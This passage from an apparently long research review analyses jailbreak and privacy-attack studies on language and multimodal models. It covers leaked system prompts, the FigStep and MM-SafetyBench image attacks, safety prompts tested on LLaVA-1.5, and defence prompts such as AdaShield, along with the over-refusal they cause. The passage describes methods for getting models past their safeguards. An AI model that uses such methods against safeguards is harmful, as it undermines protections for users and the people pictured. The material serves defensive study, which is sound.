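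One study, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), did include wrong information as a control. It reports that attacks using the correct names of the user and the model succeeded 4.1% more often, while wrong guesses made attacks slightly less effective, so it mattered that the names were correct and not just present. But two names are much less information than a system prompt, and the gain was correspondingly small.

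### Attacks developed under a different system message

These tests all concern prompt injection or company policy. The closest comparison for jailbreaks is an older, text-only study, *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024), which tested whether jailbreaks developed under one system prompt still work under another.

The experiment used seven models and three settings: no message, a short message with one sentence about being a helpful assistant, and a long message that also forbade harmful and false answers. GPTFuzzer, an automated tool, varied known jailbreaks until it had 300 for each combination of model and setting. The researchers then tried each set of 300 under the other two settings, and a classifier judged whether the replies were harmful. In the table, "none → long" means GPTFuzzer developed the jailbreaks with no message and the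 researchers tested them with the long one.

| Model | None → long | Short → long | None → short | Long → short | Short → none | Long → none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 38% | 17% | 84% | 81% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 7% | 14% | 31% | 34% | 58% | 36% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 33% | 57% | 92% | 97% | 89% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B | 76% | 54% | 99% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
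| Llama-2-13B | 27% | 35% | 94% | 66% | 95% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 81% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 96% | 96% |

The paper's most striking example is Llama-2-7B-chat, where adding the long system message cut the success rate of jailbreaks developed without one from 100% to 7%. The jailbreaks still succeeded 76% of the time on the base model, Llama-2-7B, which lacks the chat version's safety training. Success rates on the two Vicuna models barely changed under any setting.

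Unlike the 7%, the 100% follows from how the sets were built, because each contains only jailbreaks that had already worked in the setting where GPTFuzzer developed them. The researchers don't report rerunning the sets in their original settings, and some of the jailbreaks may have worked once by luck, as most of the prompts did in AutoJailbreak's first stage.

Another test in the same paper gives a better baseline. The researchers replaced each system message with a similar one and retried the jailbreaks developed under the original. Where there was no message, they used the word "None", which contains no safety advice. The second column below shows the result for that setting. The last column shows jailbreaks developed under the long message and tested under a reworded version of it.

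| Model | None → the word "None" | None → long | Long → reworded long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71% | 14% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46% | 7% | 29% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 78% | 33% | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86% | 27% | 70% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 86% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 93% |

On Llama-2-7B-chat, more than half of the jailbreaks failed after a change that should have offered no protection, so the long message's effect on that model is better described as a drop from 46% to 7% than from 100% to 7%. That drop is still large, as are the drops on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two larger Llama models.

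### Reading the prompt and practising against it

The last two columns of that table roughly compare an attacker who has an inexact copy of the target's system message with one who has none. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, jailbreaks developed under a similar long message succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 14% for those developed with no message. The similar message helped the attacker on five of the seven models, made almost no difference on Vicuna-13B, and was a disadvantage on Llama-2-7B. The comparison is imperfect because the two columns use different wordings of the long message as the target, and one wording may be easier to break.

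GPTFuzzer used only information about which attempts had succeeded while a message was in place, not the text of the messages. An attacker who can send many attempts to a live application gets the same advantage without a leak, because the application's system prompt is in place for every attempt.

A leaked system prompt is more useful if jailbreak attempts on the real application are expensive, or if the developer is likely to notice them and block the account. An attacker with the prompt can set up a private copy of the application, develop jailbreaks there and use only the best ones on the real target. This works only if the attacker can access the same model and no separate filter protects the real application.

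Comparisons that give both attackers the same number of tries don't measure the benefit of extra practice on a private copy. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, even the attacker without the prompt practised on a simulated agent built from the leaked prompt. A real attacker without the prompt would have had to practise on the actual product. The 50-point gain therefore measures only how much better the attacks were with the prompt over a fixed number of rounds.

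### What the matrix shows about defence

The researchers conclude that models with the long message have the lowest overall jailbreak success rates, but the totals they compare cover different sets of jailbreaks. The total for the long message combines jailbreaks developed with no message and with the short message, while the total for no message combines those developed with the short and long messages.

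The jailbreaks developed under the short message allow a fairer comparison between the long message and no message, because GPTFuzzer developed them under neither setting. They succeeded less often with the long message than with none on six of the seven models. The long message cut their success rate from 95% to 35% on Llama-2-13B and by 43 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but made no real difference on Vicuna-13B. It therefore protected most of these models against jailbreaks that had not been adapted to it.

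The short message gave no consistent protection. On most models, jailbreaks developed under the long message succeeded about as often with the short message as with no message. On Llama-2-13B-chat, they succeeded 97% of the time with the short message and 68% of the time with none.

The long message also failed to stop an attacker who kept trying. GPTFuzzer found 300 working jailbreaks for every model with that message in place. The paper doesn't report how many attempts this took, so it's unclear how much the message slowed the attacker.

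The researchers then searched for better system messages. A model rewrote and combined candidate messages, and those that stopped the most jailbreaks were kept for the next round. The best message for GPT-3.5 Turbo let through 0.9% of 700 jailbreaks that the search hadn't used, and the best for Llama-2-13B let through none. The best for Vicuna-13B still let through 41.4%.

These figures probably overstate the protection. The researchers chose the best messages by their scores on the same 700 jailbreaks, and they didn't run GPTFuzzer again with the new messages in place. They also report no test for over-refusal, and over-refusal could explain a score of 0%.

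The paper suggests that companies could embed such messages in their products and conceal them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) explains why security engineers distrust this kind of plan. Hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but relying on secrecy is risky. In the 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A system message that works only while attackers can't adapt to it, whether by reading it or by trial and error, doesn't meet this standard.

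### Current multimodal chatbots

None of these experiments measures how much a leaked system prompt helps an attacker jailbreak a current multimodal chatbot. Li and colleagues' screen-reading agents take images, but the attack on them was prompt injection. The 2024 experiment tested jailbreaks, but only in text and on models from 2023. Developers have since trained models to give system instructions more weight. This could make a leaked prompt less useful because the model follows its rules more reliably, or more useful if the model also gives more authority to text that resembles a system prompt.

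The gains measured on agents may also be larger than those on chatbots, because an agent's prompt contains tool names and procedures that an attacker can't easily guess. A chatbot's prompt may contain little about harmful requests that isn't already obvious from the chatbot's refusals. The customer-service experiment is closer to a chatbot jailbreak, since the attacker exploited written rules. But a refund policy exists only in the prompt, while rules against helping with weapons are also part of a model's training.

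Larger multimodal tests don't necessarily fill the gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, eight of which involved agents that work from screenshots. Every attacker could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, but not the full tool definitions. Because all the attackers had the same kind of information, the competition couldn't show how much more information would have helped them.

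A direct test would give the same attacker model the target's real system prompt, a paraphrase of it, an invented prompt of the same length, or nothing. It would use requests that combine text and images, and record success after each try to detect whether a leak saves time even if it doesn't make new jailbreaks possible. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 290 independent requests for each of the four conditions.

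## A safety prompt tested on LLaVA-1.5

Wu and colleagues, who introduced SASP, also claim that a well-designed system prompt can protect a multimodal model. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a model anyone can download, by giving it a long safety prompt and asking it about people in 170 photographs. The larger version almost stopped naming people, while the smaller version still named many of them. But the requests were plain questions like those GPT-4V had refused every time, not jailbreak attempts, so the experiment can't show whether a safety prompt would stop SASP.

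### A model with few safeguards

LLaVA-1.5 joins an image encoder to Vicuna, a text-only language model. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used only public data and trained the larger version in about a day on one eight-processor machine.

Wu and colleagues ran each version at 4-bit and 8-bit precision, meaning that each parameter was stored in 4 or 8 bits of memory. At 4 bits, the larger model's parameters take up about 6.5 gigabytes, half as much as at 8 bits, but their values are less precise, which can change how the model behaves.

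LLaVA-1.5 rarely refused harmful instructions about images to begin with. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that learning to handle images had weakened the safety training of Vicuna, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5 is built. On one set of unsafe text questions, the smaller Vicuna answered 9.5% and the LLaVA-1.5 built on it answered 26.5%. When given harmful instructions about harmless images, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 87% and the larger one 81%. These figures count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. Some of the training data was harmful, but removing the harmful examples the researchers could identify restored only part of the model's safety.

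LLaVA-1.5 was also weak on privacy. In *Multi-PA*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models for private information about the contents of images. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 refused 19% and 24% of these questions, while GPT-4o refused 54%.

A model like this gives forbidden answers without any jailbreak, so it is useful for testing whether a prompt can make it refuse. But it is a poor substitute for GPT-4V, which OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests.

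### The two prompts

The default prompt is two sentences describing a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant. The safety prompt is several hundred words long. It lists what the model may and may not discuss and defines the sensitive traits it must not infer from a person's appearance. It also requires the model to check whether the image shows a real person and whether the user wants that person's identity or a sensitive trait. If so, the model must refuse with one fixed sentence and add nothing else.

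Wu and colleagues wrote the safety prompt by hand. They don't say whether they took any of it from GPT-4V's leaked prompt, so the defence may not have depended on the leak.

### Naming people

Human evaluators sorted the replies into the same four groups as in the GPT-4V experiment. The ASR is again the share of replies that give any real name, although the "attack" here is only a question. The table gives the ASR and, in brackets, the number of photographs out of 170. For the last two columns, the researchers first asked the model about its content policy, a method they call recall.

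| LLaVA-1.5 version | Default prompt | Safety prompt | Default prompt with recall | Safety prompt with recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 57.6% (98) | 35.3% (60) | 18.2% (31) | 12.9% (22) |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 76.5% (130) | 63.5% (108) | 15.3% (26) | 1.8% (3) |
| 13 billion, 4-bit | 44.7% (76) | 4.1% (7) | 15.3% (26) | 17.0% (29) |
| 13 billion, 8-bit | 67.1% (114) | 8.2% (14) | 32.9% (56) | 11.8% (20) |

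Without recall, the safety prompt lowered the number of photographs that got a name by 38 and 22 on the smaller model, and by 69 and 100 on the larger one. If the photographs count as independent tests, the standard error of such a difference, measured in photographs, is

√( 2 × 170 × p(1 − p) )

where p is the average of the two rates. This is largest when p is one half, where it comes to about 9 photographs. Chance alone would therefore rarely produce a difference of more than 18, and all four reductions exceed that. The reduction of 22 is the least certain, since several photographs may show the same celebrity and so aren't really independent.

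Wu and colleagues dismiss that reduction, which was on the smaller model at 8 bits. They write that the safety prompt failed to make this version's output less harmful, and they suggest that the model forgets the prompt. Their table shows a modest drop in the attack success rate, but the number of correct names fell only from 78 to 64, which could be chance.

With the safety prompt, the larger model plainly refused for 156 photographs at 4 bits and 144 at 8 bits, while the smaller model never did. At 4 bits the smaller model named 38 fewer people with the prompt, but all of its replies without a name fell into the "something else" group. It may have followed the ban on names but not the instruction to refuse with a fixed sentence. Or several hundred words of instructions may have interfered with how it processed the question. In that case an irrelevant prompt of the same length might have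 worked as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The larger model probably did better because it follows long instructions more reliably. It doesn't seem much better at recognising privacy problems. In *REVAL* (2025), the smaller LLaVA-1.5 was slightly more accurate at judging whether an image contained private information (70% against 65%). When Zhang and colleagues asked both versions whether particular questions were private, they scored 53% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

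Training can teach the smaller model to refuse. After Zong and colleagues trained it on about 3,000 safety examples mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones, it went from answering 87% of harmful instructions about harmless images to answering under 1%. Those requests differed from the ones in the naming test, but the result suggests that the safety prompt had a weak effect because of the limits of prompting, not the model's size.

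### Asking about the policy first

Wu and colleagues introduced recall because they suspected that the model was forgetting the rules in a long system prompt. Before the real question, the model answers a question about its content policy, and that answer stays in the conversation. This restates the rules just before the request they apply to, which should counter any forgetting.

The best result fits this explanation well. On the smaller model at 8 bits with the safety prompt, recall reduced the attack success rate from 63.5% (108 photographs) to 1.8% (3 photographs), and plain refusals rose from 0 to 146.

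But recall also worked under the default prompt, which contains no content policy, so its effect there can't come from reminding the model of the safety prompt. On the same version of the model, it reduced the number of photographs that got a name from 130 to 26, a drop of 104, almost the same as the drop of 105 with the safety prompt. In the other three versions, recall under the default prompt lowered the number by between 50 and 67.

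With recall and the default prompt, the four versions refused between 8 and 14 photographs each, and most replies contained neither a name nor a refusal. If the model had invented a policy when asked for one and then followed it, it would probably have refused many more. The exchange about policy might instead have led the model to answer in general terms, or made it rely less on the picture. The paper doesn't report a control with an unrelated opening question, which would have been useful because a similar drop would mean that the subject of the question was irrelevant.

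The refusals suggest that a reminder explains part of the effect. On the smaller model at 8 bits, recall produced 146 refusals with the safety prompt and 11 without it. The policy in the prompt must have contributed something, even though the total number of names fell by about the same amount with or without the safety prompt.

On the larger model, recall made the safety prompt less effective. At 4 bits, the ASR rose from 4.1% to 17.0% (from 7 photographs to 29), which is well beyond chance, and plain refusals fell from 156 to 99. At 8 bits, the increase was from 14 photographs to 20, which could be chance. Wu and colleagues say only that recall doesn't notably help when the output is already harmless, which understates the fourfold increase in names at 4 bits. The model may have summarised its policy badly and then followed the summary instead of the original, but the paper doesn't print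 enough replies to check.

When a developer already uses recall, adding the safety prompt has an inconsistent effect. At 8 bits, it lowered the number of names from 26 to 3 and from 56 to 20. At 4 bits, the number went from 31 to 22 on the smaller model and from 26 to 29 on the larger one, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. A developer therefore couldn't assume that two defences that each work alone will work better together, or that a result at one precision will hold at another.

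One of the recall results is impossible as printed. For the larger model at 8 bits with the safety prompt, the paper gives an ASR of 11.8% and a refusal rate of 88.8%. These add up to 100.6%, although a reply can't be both a name and a plain refusal. They correspond to 20 and 151 photographs, or 171 out of 170. An evaluator may have counted one reply twice, or someone may have copied a figure wrongly. One photograph doesn't change the conclusions, but the error is a reason not to rely on the smallest differences in the table.

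### Inferring sensitive traits

Wu and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.5 to infer six sensitive traits from the photographs. The table shows how often it did so at 4-bit precision.

| Trait | 7 billion, default prompt | 7 billion, safety prompt | 13 billion, default prompt | 13 billion, safety prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental state | 100% | 93% | 97% | 11% |
| Personality type | 97% | 93% | 71% | 0% |
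| Financial situation | 93% | 38% | 97% | 0% |
| Education level | 100% | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| Religious attributes | 38% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Political attributes | 5% | 3% | 13% | 0% |

With the safety prompt, five of the six rates on the larger model fell to zero. Three of those had started at 13% or less, so the clearest evidence comes from personality and financial situation, which had started at 71% and 97%. At 8 bits, the larger model still inferred a mental state 36% of the time with the prompt, down from 100%.

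With the safety prompt, the smaller model still described people's personalities and mental states nearly as often as before. At 8 bits, the rate fell from 100% to 87% for personality and from 100% to 97% for mental state. The prompt reduced descriptions of financial situation and education much more. The smaller model also plainly refused 41% of these requests at 4 bits and 42% at 8 bits, although it had never done so when asked for a name. The same prompt can therefore affect two tasks quite differently, even when it forbids them in almost the same terms.

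It isn't clear which replies the evaluators counted as successes. The paper defines success as an accurate inference, but nobody can verify a stranger's mental state or personality from a celebrity photograph, and a 100% rate of accurate inferences about mental state would be remarkable. The evaluators more likely counted any inference, which would fit the safety prompt, since it forbids wrong guesses too. In that case, a reply that a smiling actor looks happy may have counted as a breach, and harmless descriptions of facial expressions could account for part of the persistent success rates on the smaller model.

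Recall might have helped here. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a question about someone's finances, but they report results only for naming people.

### Plain questions to a different model

The experiment shows that a safety prompt can make a weakly safeguarded model refuse plain requests. To defend against SASP, the prompt would have to make a model refuse even requests that an attacker has written specifically to avoid refusal.

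GPT-4V refused every plain question, a better result than any version of LLaVA-1.5 achieved with the safety prompt, but SASP still jailbroke it. A useful test of the safety prompt on GPT-4V would therefore have needed the jailbreaks, because plain questions left no room for improvement. The researchers may have been unable to replace OpenAI's system prompt, which could be why they turned to LLaVA-1.5, but they had everything they needed to attack that model. With the safety prompt, the larger version refused 156 of 170 photographs at 4 bits, so SASP now had refusals to overcome. The researchers could have tried the finished GPT-4V jailbreaks on it, or run the whole loop again with the safety prompt as the leaked text, but they report neither.

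Even if the safety prompt had held up in such a test, the result would cover only one old open model. *MultiPriv* (2025) found that most open models refused only occasionally when asked to re-identify someone, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused consistently, so the same prompt would start from very different refusal rates depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts meant to protect privacy and describe their effects as inconsistent.

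### No harmless requests

All 170 photographs showed real people, and every question asked for something the safety prompt forbids. Wu and colleagues report no test of whether the prompt also made the model refuse acceptable requests. They could easily have checked by asking it to identify cartoon characters, which the prompt explicitly allows, or to say what colour coat a celebrity was wearing.

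The safety prompt may make LLaVA-1.5 refuse safe questions, because the model easily learns to refuse too much. When Zong and colleagues trained the smaller version on safety examples alone, it stopped answering unsafe text questions, but the share of safe questions it answered fell from 91% to 42%. These safe questions sounded dangerous, such as one about how to kill a computer process. The model's average score on ordinary image benchmarks stayed at about 61%, so those benchmarks did not reveal the damage. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples raised the share of safe questions answered to 81%. A prompt may not have the same effect as training, and the LLaVA-1.5 defence experiment does not show whether it does.

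Zhang and colleagues propose a score that takes both kinds of error into account:

score = ( share of private questions refused + share of harmless questions answered ) / 2

A model that either answers everything or refuses everything scores 50%. With no safety prompt, the larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 58% and GPT-4o 64%. The best of the 27 models, Microsoft's Phi-3-vision, scored 68%. It refused 70% of private questions but answered only 65% of harmless ones.

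With the safety prompt, the larger LLaVA-1.5, run at 4 bits, refused 92% of requests to name someone. It would score 96% on this scale if it still answered every harmless question, but only 50%, no better than a model with no safeguards, if it refused 92% of those as well. Wu and colleagues' published results are compatible with either score.

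## Defence prompts against image-based jailbreaks

Wu and colleagues tested their safety prompt on LLaVA-1.5 with plain questions only. Other researchers have tested defence prompts against image-based jailbreaks, and some have also checked the effect on harmless tasks. A well-written prompt blocks most of these attacks on many models, at least when the attacker doesn't adapt to it. On some models it blocks far fewer, and one model's ASR reached 0% mainly because the prompt made the model useless.

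Results on recent models are mixed. The safety prompt of Sansoterra and colleagues helped the larger of their two Qwen3-VL models but made the smaller one less safe on one benchmark. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 recent multimodal models without giving them examples first, and describes safeguards built for one type of input as easy to bypass by combining types. Its benchmark separately records how well the harm is hidden in the text and in the image, which matters because a defence prompt has to make the model notice both.

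Most recent work treats defence prompts as a baseline to improve on. Both *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) and *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety over several turns of conversation, use AdaShield, a 2024 method, as a comparison. *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reorders AdaShield's text to emphasise defence more, and reports better protection against two image attacks, one of which comes from the same paper. The most detailed measurements of AdaShield are on open models from 2023. They help explain why defence prompts succeed or fail, but are a poor guide to the attack success rate on a current commercial model.

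### Why a picture gets past a text defence

In an image-based jailbreak, the typed text can be a harmless request about the picture, while the forbidden subject appears only in the picture, as writing or as an object. A filter that checks only the typed text will not detect that subject.

A multimodal model can read text in an image but may not have learned to refuse forbidden requests written there. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how developers build open multimodal models, usually by connecting an image encoder to a language model that has already had safety training. Further training teaches the combined model that a picture of a word means the same as the typed word, but does not teach it to refuse forbidden requests in pictures as it would typed ones. The FigStep attack therefore writes the forbidden request into an image. It succeeded 82.5% of the time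 on average across six open models, and the attacker only had to send one message and read the reply.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, measured how much using an image raises the attack success rate (ASR). They wrote 1,680 questions in 13 categories and asked each one as plain text, then with the key phrase moved into an image. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the average ASR rose from 41% to 72% when the image combined a generated picture with text.

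That average hides two very different groups. Eight categories cover plainly harmful subjects, such as fraud and malware. The other five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and advice on law, finance and health. Averaging each group separately gives the following:

| Categories | Text only | With image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight plainly harmful categories | 11% | 56% |
| Politics, government, law, finance and health | 88% | 99% |

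The image made a large difference where the model had learned to refuse the typed question. It added little in the second group, because LLaVA-1.5 answered most of those questions even without the image.

A picture can help a jailbreak succeed even when the harmful words are not hidden in it. Liu and colleagues also paired each of 300 harmful typed questions with either a relevant or an unrelated picture. With unrelated pictures, the ASR was about 5% for illegal activities and 2% for hate speech. It was substantially higher with relevant pictures, although the typed questions were just as openly harmful. Liu and colleagues suspect that a relevant picture makes the model rely more on the connection between image and text, which had no safety training. If so, extracting and checking the text in an image would not be a complete defence.

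A defence prompt is typed, and *Render Before Reading* found that models strongly prefer typed instructions to instructions in an image when the two conflict. In an attack like FigStep, however, the user's typed text and the image work together. Gong and colleagues point out that the text directs the model to the image for its task. The defence prompt therefore has to tell the model to judge the image's content before acting on it, a step the user's text leaves out.

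### Reminding ChatGPT to be responsible

Researchers first tested defence prompts on text. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed one short reminder before the user's message and another after it, both telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. Using only one reminder worked less well.

Xie and colleagues combined 58 published jailbreaks with 10 harmful instructions and ran all 580 combinations five times on each model.

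| Model | No reminder | Self-reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The 67.2% is higher than a random set of jailbreaks would give, because the researchers kept only those that had worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. That selection doesn't explain the drop to 19.3%, since both figures come from the same set.

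The reminder helped Vicuna least, and Vicuna's developers had put little emphasis on safety in training. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values it refers to. One model is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because the reminder contains no definition of harmful content or instructions for refusing.

The effect also varied by attack. When the researchers used a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to disclose well-represented email addresses, the reminder cut the attack success rate from 63% to 21%. Against a multi-step version that included a fake agreement from ChatGPT, it cut the rate only from 93% to 80%.

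Performance on 12 standard language tasks hardly changed. The largest loss was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, possibly because the reminder made ChatGPT choose the cautious "neutral" answer more often. These tasks are a weak test for over-refusal, though, because a model that refuses anything mentioning poison could still translate news articles well.

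### The first prompts for images

Liu and colleagues also tried a safety prompt that told models to refuse malicious questions, and report that it significantly reduced the ASR. This result is harder to interpret because 708 of the benchmark's 1,680 questions (42%) are about politics, government, law, finance or health. They acknowledge that the key phrases about law, finance and health are typically not harmful, but include them because an AI model lacks the expertise to answer safely. A prompt that makes a model refuse every question about pensions will therefore lower its ASR on this benchmark. Some developers may want models to refuse such questions, but many would call it over-refusal.

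Gong and colleagues rated their own defence prompt less highly. The prompt told the model to check the image for writing, and not to help if the writing was harmful. The undefended rates in this table come from the paper's test of another defence, adding random noise to the image.

| Model | No defence | Defence prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92% | 68% |
| MiniGPT4 | 90% | 64% |
| CogVLM | 82% | 48% |

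Gong and colleagues call the prompt ineffective, which is fair for a developer who needs to stop the attack, since about half or more of the attempts still succeeded. But the prompt did reduce the attack's success rate. The percentages fit the smaller, 50-question version of their test set, where chance could account for a difference of up to nearly 20 points, and all three drops are larger than that.

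### AdaShield's fixed prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, tried to find out which instructions a defence prompt needs. Their fixed version, AdaShield-S, is a short paragraph that goes before the user's text. It tells the model to do four things:

- Check the picture for writing or objects that suggest something harmful.
- Consider the picture and the typed instruction together.
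- Reply with a set apology if the content is harmful.
- Otherwise carry out the instruction.

The researchers removed or changed these parts one at a time. Without a fixed apology, the prompt lost most of its effect. On CogVLM, the ASR for FigStep rose from 0% to 81%, close to the 85% with no defence, and on LLaVA-1.5 it rose from 26% to 62%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a defence prompt must specify exactly how the model should refuse.

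The scoring method may exaggerate this. The test used a keyword judge, which counts every reply as a successful attack unless it contains a stock phrase such as an apology. The set apology in the prompt is one of those phrases. A reply that declined in some other way, or was vague and useless, would have counted as a jailbreak. The paper gives no scores from a second judge for this test, so some of the 81% may be harmless replies without an apology.

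The best wording also differed between models. A shorter prompt that told the model to check only the picture let through 0.2% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 26% for the full prompt. On CogVLM, the shorter prompt let through 24% and the full one none.

### Refining the prompt and choosing one for each input

A single prompt can't easily contain rules for every subject, and Wang and colleagues found that theirs did poorly on law, economics and healthcare. AdaShield-A, the adaptive version, builds a collection of prompts instead:

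1. The target model receives a known attack along with the current defence prompt.
2. If the attack works, a second model, Vicuna-13B, reads the failed prompt and the harmful reply, and writes a better prompt with more specific rules.
3. The target tries again with the new prompt. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a keyword check finds a refusal.
4. The researchers test the successful prompt on a few other attacks. GPT-4 rewrites the prompts that pass, for variety, and the collection stores each one with the attack that led to it.

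The check in step 4 was lenient, since a prompt passed if its ASR on those other attacks was below 80%.

When a new input arrives, AdaShield-A compares it with the stored attacks. CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, produces one list for the picture and one for the text, and joining them gives a single vector z. If zᵢ is the vector for the stored attack i, the method finds the closest match,

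i\* = the i with the highest cos(z, zᵢ)

and uses the prompt stored with that attack, but only if the similarity is above 0.7. Otherwise it treats the input as harmless and adds no defence prompt.

Refining the prompts reduced ASR more than choosing the closest one did. On the MM-SafetyBench attacks, LLaVA-1.5's ASR was 24% with the fixed prompt, 18% with a randomly chosen refined prompt and 15% with the closest one. The refined prompts were partly specific to the model they were refined on. With prompts refined on CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5's ASR was 22% on MM-SafetyBench and 25% on FigStep, hardly better than the 24% and 26% with the fixed prompt.

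### Results by model, attack and judge

Wang and colleagues tested both versions and FigStep's defence prompt on three open models. They scored attacks with the keyword judge and with a GPT model that judged whether the reply addressed the harmful request. For harmless tasks they used MM-Vet, a benchmark of 218 questions about images that test skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic.

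| Model and defence | MM-SafetyBench ASR (keywords) | MM-SafetyBench ASR (GPT) | FigStep ASR (keywords) | FigStep ASR (GPT) | MM-Vet score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 76% | 68% | 70% | 87% | 36.8 |
| FigStep's prompt | 70% | 59% | 65% | 81% | 33.1 |
| AdaShield-S | 24% | 21% | 26% | 36% | 35.2 |
| AdaShield-A | 15% | 15% | 10% | 22% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM, none | 84% | 72% | 85% | 63% | 50.0 |
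| FigStep's prompt | 38% | 26% | 20% | 16% | 27.4 |
| AdaShield-S | 16% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 45.9 |
| AdaShield-A | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, none | 66% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 14.8 |
| FigStep's prompt | 5% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 |
| AdaShield-S | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| AdaShield-A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |

AdaShield does make attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM less successful. The GPT judge, which doesn't depend on finding an apology, also recorded large drops in attack success with the fixed prompt, for example from 68% to 21% on LLaVA-1.5. However, it still counted more than a fifth of FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5 as successful against even the adaptive version, about twice as many as keyword matching did. Some replies probably contained an apology and then the forbidden content.

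FigStep's defence prompt did little for LLaVA-1.5 and much more for CogVLM. Gong and colleagues also found that it helped CogVLM more. LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, the model that the self-reminder helped least. AdaShield's success on LLaVA-1.5 suggests that explicit instructions can partly make up for weak safety training, though the three prompts differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

A keyword judge can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. With no defence, FigStep's ASR on MiniGPT-v2 was 96% by keywords but 3% by the GPT judge. The model almost never apologised, but it also almost never gave the attacker the content requested in the image. AdaShield-S cut the keyword ASR to 0%, but by the GPT judge's stricter measure there were few successful attacks to prevent, and the defence lowered the model's score on harmless tasks from 14.8 to 1.4.

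The choice of attack mattered most on CogVLM, where AdaShield-S stopped every FigStep attack but 16% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded, as judged by keyword matching. FigStep always puts its request in the image as text, which the AdaShield-S prompt tells the model to look for.

All of these attacks put meaningful content in the picture. Wang and colleagues designed AdaShield only for attacks of this type. They left attacks that make small, calculated pixel changes for future work. A picture altered this way may contain nothing a model would recognise as harmful, even if it is prompted to examine the picture carefully.

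### A separate test of the same prompts

*MMJ-Bench* (2024) retested AdaShield on six models, which is useful because people who design a defence have an incentive to test it where it works. The table shows the results on attacks from MM-SafetyBench.

| Model | No defence | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
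| Qwen-VL | 27.0% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 12.5% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 21.5% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Average | 22.2% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

These results support the claim that a defence prompt can stop most fixed image attacks. The fixed prompt was weakest on MiniGPT4-7B, where it stopped only about half of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 items, which would mean that successes fell from 25 to 13, about as large a drop as chance could plausibly produce.

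The results support the adaptive version, AdaShield-A, less strongly. Its attack success rate (ASR) was on average only 1.5 points lower than the fixed prompt's, and it did slightly worse on LLaVA-1.6. A developer might reasonably decide that this improvement alone doesn't justify maintaining a collection of refined prompts. The better argument for AdaShield-A is that it can leave harmless inputs alone.

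Even without a defence, measurements of the same attack can also differ widely between papers. For LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench attacks, MMJ-Bench found an ASR of 27%, whereas Liu and colleagues had found 72% to 73%, depending on the model's size, and Wang and colleagues 68% or 76%, depending on the judge. Both MMJ-Bench and AdaShield-S's own paper found that the prompt cut the ASR by at least two thirds. But a developer who compared the 24% with AdaShield-S in its own paper to the undefended 27% in MMJ-Bench would conclude that the prompt was nearly useless.

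### What happens to harmless requests

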